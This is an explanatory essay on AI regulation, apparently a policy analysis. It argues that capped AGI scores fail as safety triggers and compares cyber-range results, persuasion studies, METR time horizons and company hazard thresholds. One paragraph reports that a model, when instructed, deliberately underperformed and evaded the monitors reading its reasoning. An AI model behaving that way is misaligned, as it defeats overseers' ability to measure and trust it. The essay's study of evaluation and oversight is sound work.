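| Recursive AI | Do all the research needed to build markedly better AI, without human input |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people |

Pandemic AI and Cyberwarfare AI are the most likely to come early, because a specialized system could meet either definition. Such a system might be unable to recognize rhythm or form lasting memories, and its AGI score would then be low.

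The best evidence so far comes from cybersecurity. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the first of the company's models to do so. Roughly, this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks that use them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the designation when the model came out two days later.

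Astra got 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While working on them, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests by experts, it built an attack on a hardened browser that only required the browser to open a file. The attack then escaped the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine.

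The designation led OpenAI to delay parts of the model's development and release, strengthen its safeguards and limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, although nobody had settled whether Astra was AGI.

Tests by others support the developer's own assessment of dangerous ability. Such tests are useful because a company may misjudge its own model, and a claim of dangerous ability can also serve as advertising. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

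### Attacks on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests whether models can take over a simulated company network, which it calls a cyber range. The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

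| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

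The Last Ones has weak defences and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Zero Energy is harder because it has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models' goal was to control the research department's Windows machines, without instructions on how to do it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

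The result doesn't prove that Astra could break into any well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an intrusion, and an important Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but warned against concluding that AI can reliably defeat every hardened target.

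Help Net Security gives the median cost of a successful attack as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if neither model is better than a good human hacker, the lower cost means many more people could afford the equivalent of one.

AISI ran into a ceiling effect too. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks every time. AISI normally limits how much text a model can process per task. Without this limit, success rates were too high to estimate how long a task the models could handle. AISI responded by building harder tests, including ranges like Zero Energy.

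Nobody seems to have published an AGI score for any of these models. If Astra, like GPT-5, gets zero for long-term memory storage, it can score at most 90, and a law that applies only from 95 wouldn't cover it. Astra may score higher, but the ten domains include no hacking test, so the score could have stayed the same while results on Zero Energy went from no successful attacks to success in every completed run.

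### Persuasion, which none of the ten domains covers

The AGI score has no persuasion test either. This is a gap in coverage rather than a ceiling effect, because a system's persuasiveness wouldn't affect its score even at levels far below human.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The team includes researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

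The human persuaders were strong opponents. They included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. All three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
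|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance. (The last row compares them with the AI in the same experiment. By that measure, they were 6.0 points behind before coaching.) None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the average for AI.

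Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to human writing speed and length. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well across all the groups, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

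At human speed, the AI was therefore about as persuasive as a coached champion, and it did better only because it wrote so much faster. The AGI score doesn't include persuasion, but it does include writing speed, which is worth one point. GPT-5 already has that point, so the extra speed that made the difference here adds nothing to the score. Three of the six AI models in the experiments came out before GPT-5, whose total was 57, though Claude Opus 4.6, which consistently did best, is newer.

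In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers reached again, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers in text conversations with strangers, so we can learn little from the study about a speech or a talk between friends. I would worry less about fading if a campaign could repeat its messages, but these experiments didn't test repetition.

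 Repeated conversations might keep the effect alive, or people might tire of them.

### What happens after 100 percent

*From AGI to ASI* describes how much room may remain above a score of 100. It treats intelligence as a continuum based on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle represent, with more weight on simpler tasks. Human-level AGI lies somewhere along the continuum, and superintelligence lies much further up. An ideal agent that no real computer could run lies at the far end.

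The paper discusses four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, new kinds of AI, large groups of AI systems working together, and AI that improves AI. The group route is a particular problem for a capped total. Many copies of a system could divide up a problem, share what they learn, and achieve far more together than any of them could alone, but each copy and the group as a whole would still score 100.

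*From AGI to ASI* also suggests that society may face a series of transformations instead of a single one when AGI arrives. A trigger at 100 would take effect at the start of that series. If later systems needed stricter safeguards, regulators would have to base them on another measurement.

How much this matters depends on whether AI keeps improving. The paper estimates that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, but says progress could slow by the end of the decade. If systems stopped improving near the human level, a total capped at 100 would miss little. The paper calls this unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems, because more computing power lets them run faster and in more copies, which people can't do.

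### Don't abilities rise together?

The total could still be a fair proxy for danger if dangerous abilities usually improve along with everything else, so that models that do better on memory tests are also better at hacking. There is some evidence for this. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and co-workers, who found that many abilities of AI systems are strongly correlated with the computing power used to train them.

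Systems with the same total can differ widely in a particular skill, even when the total and that skill are strongly correlated. Suppose the total and hacking skill have a correlation of 0.9. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, as is usually assumed, hacking skill among systems with the same total would still have a standard deviation 44 percent as large as among all systems (the square root of 1 − 0.9²). A law applies to individual systems, so a few systems with ordinary totals but unusually strong hacking skill would be a serious problem.

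The cap also weakens the correlation as systems improve. A model with full marks in mathematics can't gain more points there, even if the general progress that improves its mathematics also makes it much better at hacking. Once every leading model scores 100, the total no longer varies among them, so it can't correlate with anything.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is almost a sixfold increase per year, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. The estimate has weaknesses, including the small number of long tasks. Still, a score that can only rise from GPT-5's 57 to 100 can't reflect such growth for long.

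The reply is more persuasive for dangers that nobody has thought to test. A rise in general ability could be a reason to look for them, and a capped total can show such a rise below the human level.

### Is reaching 100 percent warning enough?

Another reply is that the total can work as a trigger even though it can't measure superintelligence, because a system must presumably reach the human level before it can greatly exceed it. A trigger at 95 or 100 would therefore take effect in time.

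This is mostly right for superintelligence. The exception is that the definition requires a system to exceed people in only "virtually all" domains, so a system that far surpassed people in nine domains but stored no new memories might qualify with a score of 90. A lower threshold would deal with this case.

For hacking or pathogens, no threshold on the total is clearly low enough. A threshold of 50 would have covered GPT-5, but it would probably also cover every leading model since. The law would then require the same safeguards for a model that fails every attack on Zero Energy and one that completes them all. Regulators could accept those false alarms if the obligation were light, such as a duty to run further safety tests, but they would find it harder to justify strict limits on access.

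The warning might also come late. Hendrycks and colleagues published GPT-5's score two months after the model came out, but OpenAI says that a model with Astra's cyber abilities needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Ability can also change between releases. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that had the same name as the old one but completed The Last Ones twice as often.

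A test score also reflects a system's ability only if the system is trying. OpenAI found that Astra could evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it to underperform without revealing it. OpenAI has mostly seen this behaviour under instruction, and in its other tests Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. But any trigger based on test scores, capped or not, could fail if a model deliberately did badly.

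### Do weak domains limit the danger?

A system with no long-term memory may be unable to do much harm. This reply draws on Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and it works well for some of the dangers on their list. A system would struggle to operate indefinitely and defend itself, or to manage a research programme lasting months, if it forgot what happened last week.

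Other dangerous tasks are shorter. Conversations in the persuasion experiments lasted about 14 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's median successful attack on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours. A model that keeps everything in working memory may still fail on jobs that last for weeks, but an attack can succeed before that becomes a problem.

People can also supply what a system lacks. A criminal with a good memory and no technical skill could keep track of the plan while the AI system does the hacking. AISI didn't measure how much its models would help a human attacker, though it said human guidance might improve their results. OpenAI distinguishes harm by people who misuse a model from harm by a model that acts without permission. Weak memory protects better against the second kind, because nobody is there to make up for it.

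Where the weakest necessary ability limits the danger, a regulator should look at that ability rather than the total, because high scores in nine other domains can hide a low score in that one.

### Existing promises about AGI and superintelligence

Some agreements and proposals already depend on AGI or superintelligence, but the best-known ones don't use an AGI score. The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI relied on a declaration of AGI and concerned commercial rights, not safety. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that the two companies had earlier thought of AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. That standard isn't capped at the human level, but a profitable narrow product could meet it.

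Also in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and keep control. Regulators enforcing the ban would need to recognise systems approaching superintelligence. They could use a capped total to identify a system that had reached the human level, but not to measure how far beyond it the system had gone.

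Aguilera Briones argues that people should also ask who wrote a public standard, who certifies the result and who can change it. An author who profits from a particular verdict may be right, but is less suitable as the judge. These questions apply to standards for specific dangers as much as to standards for AGI. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold and also decided that Astra had crossed it. AISI published its Zero Energy results almost three months after the model's release.

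## Measures and triggers that respond above the human level

Regulators who want stricter safeguards for more capable systems need a measure that keeps rising after those systems surpass human performance. Several measures do this because their scores aren't capped at the human level. They still stop working at some point, usually when researchers run out of suitable tasks, opponents or judges.

### Ratios of time, actions and money

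A scorer can divide the resources a person needs for a task by the resources an AI system needs. This is possible with ARC Prize's action counts, in which Astra needed about half as many moves as the human baseline while its score stayed below 100. The ratio has no cap, but the shortest possible solution still limits it.

Researchers can also compare two AI systems without a human reference. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, piloted this approach in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. They worked with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. METR could compare the next model with Fable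 5 in the same way, so the measurements could continue above the human level. But the pilot covers only one task, and there is a limit to how fast the script can run.

Money is another possible unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. A further 1 percent speed-up took people roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had horizons between $0 and $3,300.

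The contest has no pass mark, so the measure can distinguish GPT-5.5, which made the training about 1 percent faster, from Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5 percent faster. But the horizon depends directly on METR's figure for human cost, which METR considers very uncertain.

### Head-to-head ratings

Chess players have used a scale without a maximum for decades. The Elo system predicts a player's average result from the difference d between that player's rating and the opponent's:

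expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two chess programs that both beat every person would tie on a human percentile scale, but they can play each other, and the better one will get a higher Elo rating. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent, and one rated 400 points above about 91 percent.

Ratings become less informative when opponents are badly mismatched, just as test scores do when questions are too easy. At a gap of 800 points the stronger player should score 99 percent, so it would be hard to tell from 100 games whether the true gap was 800 points or 1,000. Including players of intermediate strength solves this. If A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 above C, organisers can estimate the gap between A and C without relying on their lopsided games.

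A game can also have a ceiling. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw, and no later player can beat them.

A more serious problem for regulators is that ratings are relative to the opponents faced. Suppose AI attackers and AI defenders compete on simulated networks, and both improve at the same rate. The attackers' ratings would stay the same even as the attackers became far more dangerous to a company that still used last year's defences. To detect this, a trigger at a fixed rating would need some old, unchanged opponents in the pool.

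Most work has no winner unless a judge chooses one. If the judges are people, the ceiling returns when they can no longer tell which of two answers is better. For example, a judge who can't follow either of two proofs may prefer the better-written one.

### Unsolved problems with checkable answers

A test made of problems no person has solved starts above the human level. It works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, anyone with a computer can check a claimed factorisation of a huge number by multiplying the factors, even if no person could have found them.

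Mathematicians can use a proof language such as Lean to check proofs, as with a set of 68 Erdős problems, of which Astra solved two. In computer security, an attack either works or fails, and a count of the flaws an AI finds has no limit except the number in the software. *From AGI to ASI* cites an OpenAI report that AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them.

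The results are harder to interpret than an exam score. A problem may have stayed open because it is extremely difficult or because few people tried it, so it is hard to tell from two solutions out of 68 how much better a model must be to solve a third. A model that solves none might be close to solving one or far from it. Each problem can also be used only once, because later models can learn a published solution. Many dangerous abilities, such as manipulating an official over several months, don't produce an answer that anyone can check.

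### How METR's time horizon ran out of tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expresses an AI system's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means how long the tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
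2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses one half.

The curve is the same shape as the one for test questions in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the system's horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon completes 80 percent of four-hour tasks, 50 percent of 16-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour tasks.

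A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. It does not mean that the system can work unsupervised for 16 hours, or that it has an even chance of success on every 16-hour task. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

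Nothing in the formula limits h. METR's original paper found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. (METR has changed its set of tasks, which is why GPT-5 has more than one figure.)

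But the estimate needs tasks that a model fails. In the example with β = 1, doubling the horizon from 16 to 32 hours raises success on one-hour tasks only from 94 to 97 percent, but on 16-hour tasks from 50 to 67 percent. Long tasks show the improvement clearly, but METR had few of them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used to estimate the original horizon mostly took people eight hours or less.

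In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimated horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. If a model solved three of five such tasks, its true success rate on similar ones could plausibly be between 15 and 95 percent. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

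The top of the interval is more than six times the bottom. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons have recently doubled every four months. At that pace, the gap represents about 11 months of progress. The interval for Opus 4.6 was even wider, at 5 to 66 hours, so the two models' intervals overlap almost completely. A law that applied to models with time horizons of 24 hours or more would have to specify whether it meant the best estimate, the bottom of the interval or the top.

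With few long tasks, the estimated time horizon also depends more on statistical choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted curves from becoming extreme. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but changed earlier models' horizons less.

In November METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the situation in its title. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its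 staff considered none of the designs useful. Adding more coding tasks would have extended the old scale without revealing this weakness.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what models can do without first writing out their reasoning, and its tasks are also becoming too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The post therefore gives Astra's horizon only as a range, from eight minutes to an hour. Its researchers had earlier predicted that no-CoT horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028.

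Equal multiples of human task time aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

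Some critics doubt that the horizon reflects real work well at any length. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to contrived tasks and a small, biased sample of people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points to much shorter horizons inside AI companies. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

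METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that its horizon is closer to what a new hire could do than to what an experienced employee could. I find the critics' case against using the chart to forecast automation persuasive. For a trigger, the better response is to measure horizons on work close to the relevant danger, such as hacking or AI research.

### A score with no human ceiling that nobody can compute

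The Legg-Hutter score avoids running out of tasks by including every task that a computer could represent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who devised it, are also co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*. In simplified notation, the score of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Each μ is an environment, meaning a task and its rules for giving rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

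Human performance appears nowhere in the formula, so it sets no ceiling.

Nobody can calculate the result, because finding K for an environment would require ruling out every shorter program, but some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. A researcher could test an agent on a sample of short programs instead. Most of these would be trivial, and the sample would depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another.

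The score is also a weighted sum, so strong results can offset weak ones. A regulator couldn't use it to decide whether a particular model needs safeguards.

### Three rules, five profiles

Uncapped measures make other kinds of trigger possible. The table applies three rules to the invented profiles from earlier, with scores given as multiples of the human level: A (all ten domains at 1), B (all at 5), C (five at 10, five at 0.5), D (all at 0.75) and E (five at 1.5, five at 0.5).

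| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped total at 100 | Fires | Fires | | | |
| Any domain at three times the reference | | Fires | Fires | | |
| Every domain at the reference and one at three times | | Fires | | | |

The capped total measures breadth, which matters if the worry is that AI will replace whole occupations or operate without people to cover for its weaknesses. The rule misses C and treats A and B alike.

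The rule for any single domain responds to extreme strength in that domain. It would catch a system that is exceptional at hacking but has no long-term memory, provided that hacking is one of the domains. It misses A, even if someone runs a million copies of A to defraud people. It would also miss a system at 2.9 times the human level in every domain.

A rule that requires both breadth and a peak comes closer to tracking superintelligence, though a system could meet it by matching people in nine domains and tripling their performance in one. It triggers only when the other two rules both do, so it can't give an earlier warning than either. It also misses C, and would still do so if C's scores in its weak domains rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

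A regulator could combine the rules by requiring further tests when either simple rule is triggered, which would cover A, B and C. Reserving strict controls for B would be risky, however, because C's strengths might include making pathogens, and its poor hearing would not reduce that danger.

Any rule about peaks also needs tests on which a score can be high enough to trigger it. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, a perfect score is less than three times the human average and less than three standard deviations above it, so no system could reach a threshold set at either level. Anyone drafting such a law should first check that a perfect score would trigger it.

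### How AI companies word their thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind base their safeguards on hazard thresholds, not on an AGI score. The entries below paraphrase OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The companies revise these documents, so other versions may differ.

| Company | Danger | Threshold | What it refers to |
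|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Help for a person |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work unaided | Outcome |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | Outcome |
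| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, High | Is like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Human worker |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, Critical | Acts as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Human worker or outcome |
| Anthropic | Chemistry and biology | Helps attackers make novel weapons | Outcome |
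| Anthropic | AI research | Speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one | Outcome |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Outcome |
| Google DeepMind | AI research, automation | Fully automates any Google team working on improving AI, at a similar cost | Human team |
| Google DeepMind | AI research, acceleration | Contributes to AI progress well above historical rates | Outcome |

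Thresholds defined by an outcome don't need a human reference. A novel weapon is equally dangerous whether the system that designed it is slightly or vastly better than a biologist. The thresholds that do compare systems with people use workers with relevant skills, a much higher standard than a well-educated adult.

Once a system has crossed the highest threshold for a danger, however, its label stays the same even if later models are more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with a model. The card calls the GPT-6.2 models the company's most capable yet for cybersecurity and places them at Critical, the level GPT-6 Astra had already reached. AISI's results do show a difference between the two Astra models, since GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks cost less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra's.

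A system below the top level can still move up. GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first released model to reach High for AI self-improvement, and a successor could reach Critical. A company can always add levels, but it has to define them before a system reaches them.

Thresholds for the pace of research are easier to extend because the measured pace can keep rising. Anthropic sets its threshold at a doubling, and OpenAI sets one of its thresholds at a fivefold speed-up. A regulator could use the two as successive thresholds after checking that both are measured from the same starting period.

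Anthropic's threshold shows how hard such a number is to measure. In August 2026 the company said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold, according to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI speeding up the development of better AI). METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and, in a report published on November 5, estimated that the pace of progress was about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

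Part of the evidence was an estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that test scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's way of combining many benchmarks on one scale with no fixed maximum. Ratios of scores mean little on such a scale, but a rise of 20 points a year is twice as fast as a rise of 10 if a point means the same throughout.

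A single index still hides differences between domains. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. The top score also does not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that both models at the top of the index fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

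Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends partly on the wording. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate, just short of double. Yet Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

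By contrast, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People may overestimate their own gains, but the two figures needn't conflict. If half of a project becomes 12 times as fast and the other half stays the same, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't settle the matter. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised an Anthropic report on where the company stood against its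 policy. Even a threshold with plenty of headroom can be a poor trigger if only the company it restricts can see the measurements.

### Watching the peaks and the floor

Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both a model's peaks and its general floor, the level of ability it reaches in every area. They note that companies currently use their safety frameworks to look for peaks in areas such as weapons and hacking. They argue that a rising floor can give an earlier signal, because complex attacks need several abilities at once, including reasoning, coding and subject knowledge. A rising floor also makes new peaks more likely.

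They want developers to publish jaggedness profiles in a standard form, so that people can compare the risks of different models. One model might be very persuasive but often get facts wrong. Another might be good at hacking and easy to trick into ignoring its safeguards. The two could have the same average score but need different precautions.

Morris and colleagues suggest that governments watch which peaks are growing fastest. If models were improving rapidly at finding software flaws, for example, banks and power grid operators could strengthen their defences before attackers had the same tools. Peaks in coding or learning new skills could be an early sign of self-improving AI.

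Morris and colleagues leave open whether jaggedness, or uneven ability across tasks, makes AI more or less dangerous. A system that is brilliant at one thing but lacks common sense may cause accidents or pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. But an uneven system may also depend on people to fill its gaps, which would make it less likely to escape human control than one with even abilities. The researchers call for more work on this question. Their proposals are their own opinion, not Google DeepMind's policy.

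Their scale is a poor fit for some of this advice. Because it clips results at human level, a model could appear to be getting smoother as its weaker domains improved, even while its most dangerous ability pulled further ahead. Clipping is useful in a chart for ordinary users, but regulators should ask for the unclipped results as well.

### Objections

Hazard thresholds cover only the dangers that developers anticipated. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no threshold for persuasion, for example, although Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation that year. A general trigger can partly fill such gaps. It could require the developer to look for new dangers before release if the floor rises sharply or any domain passes three times the human level. This would allow time for a search but couldn't guarantee that it would find anything.

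Rules about peaks have the opposite problem of catching harmless tools. A pocket calculator is far more than three times as fast as a person at arithmetic, and chess programs have been superhuman for decades. Regulators could exempt systems that lack a minimum level of general ability. Morris and colleagues expect a system with a low floor to have less effect on society even if it has a few great strengths. A minimum of half the human level in every domain would exempt the calculator and still cover C.

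It would also exempt a specialised system that could only design pathogens, one of the dangers on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. It might even exempt a model like GPT-5, because it scored zero for memory storage. A better exemption would depend on the subject. It could spare superhuman arithmetic from review but not superhuman virology, however limited the system was otherwise.

Cost is a harder objection to answer. METR says running its time-horizon tests on one model usually takes at least one to two weeks. Building the tests takes much longer, because people have to do the tasks too. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for the expenditure horizon, one person's attempt at a 16-hour task costs $2,400, and an attempt at a month-long task costs about $24,000. A set of 100 month-long tasks with three successful attempts at each would cost $7.2 million, not counting failed attempts. Governments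 could afford this, but the tests might be out of date by the time the results were ready.

Testers can save money by dropping the human comparison when the outcome is what matters. For example, they can measure whether an AI system can break into a power company's network, how often and at what cost, without knowing how long a person would take. Comparing each model with its predecessor is also cheaper than hiring experts for every task. Neither method works well for research judgment or persuasion over many months, where people may need a long time to agree on whether the system did well.

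A law can also state in advance what happens when a test becomes too easy to measure a model's ability. It could treat a model that completes nearly all the hardest tasks as above the threshold until someone builds a harder test. Some models would be subject to unnecessary safeguards, but this would give their developers a good reason to pay for better tests.
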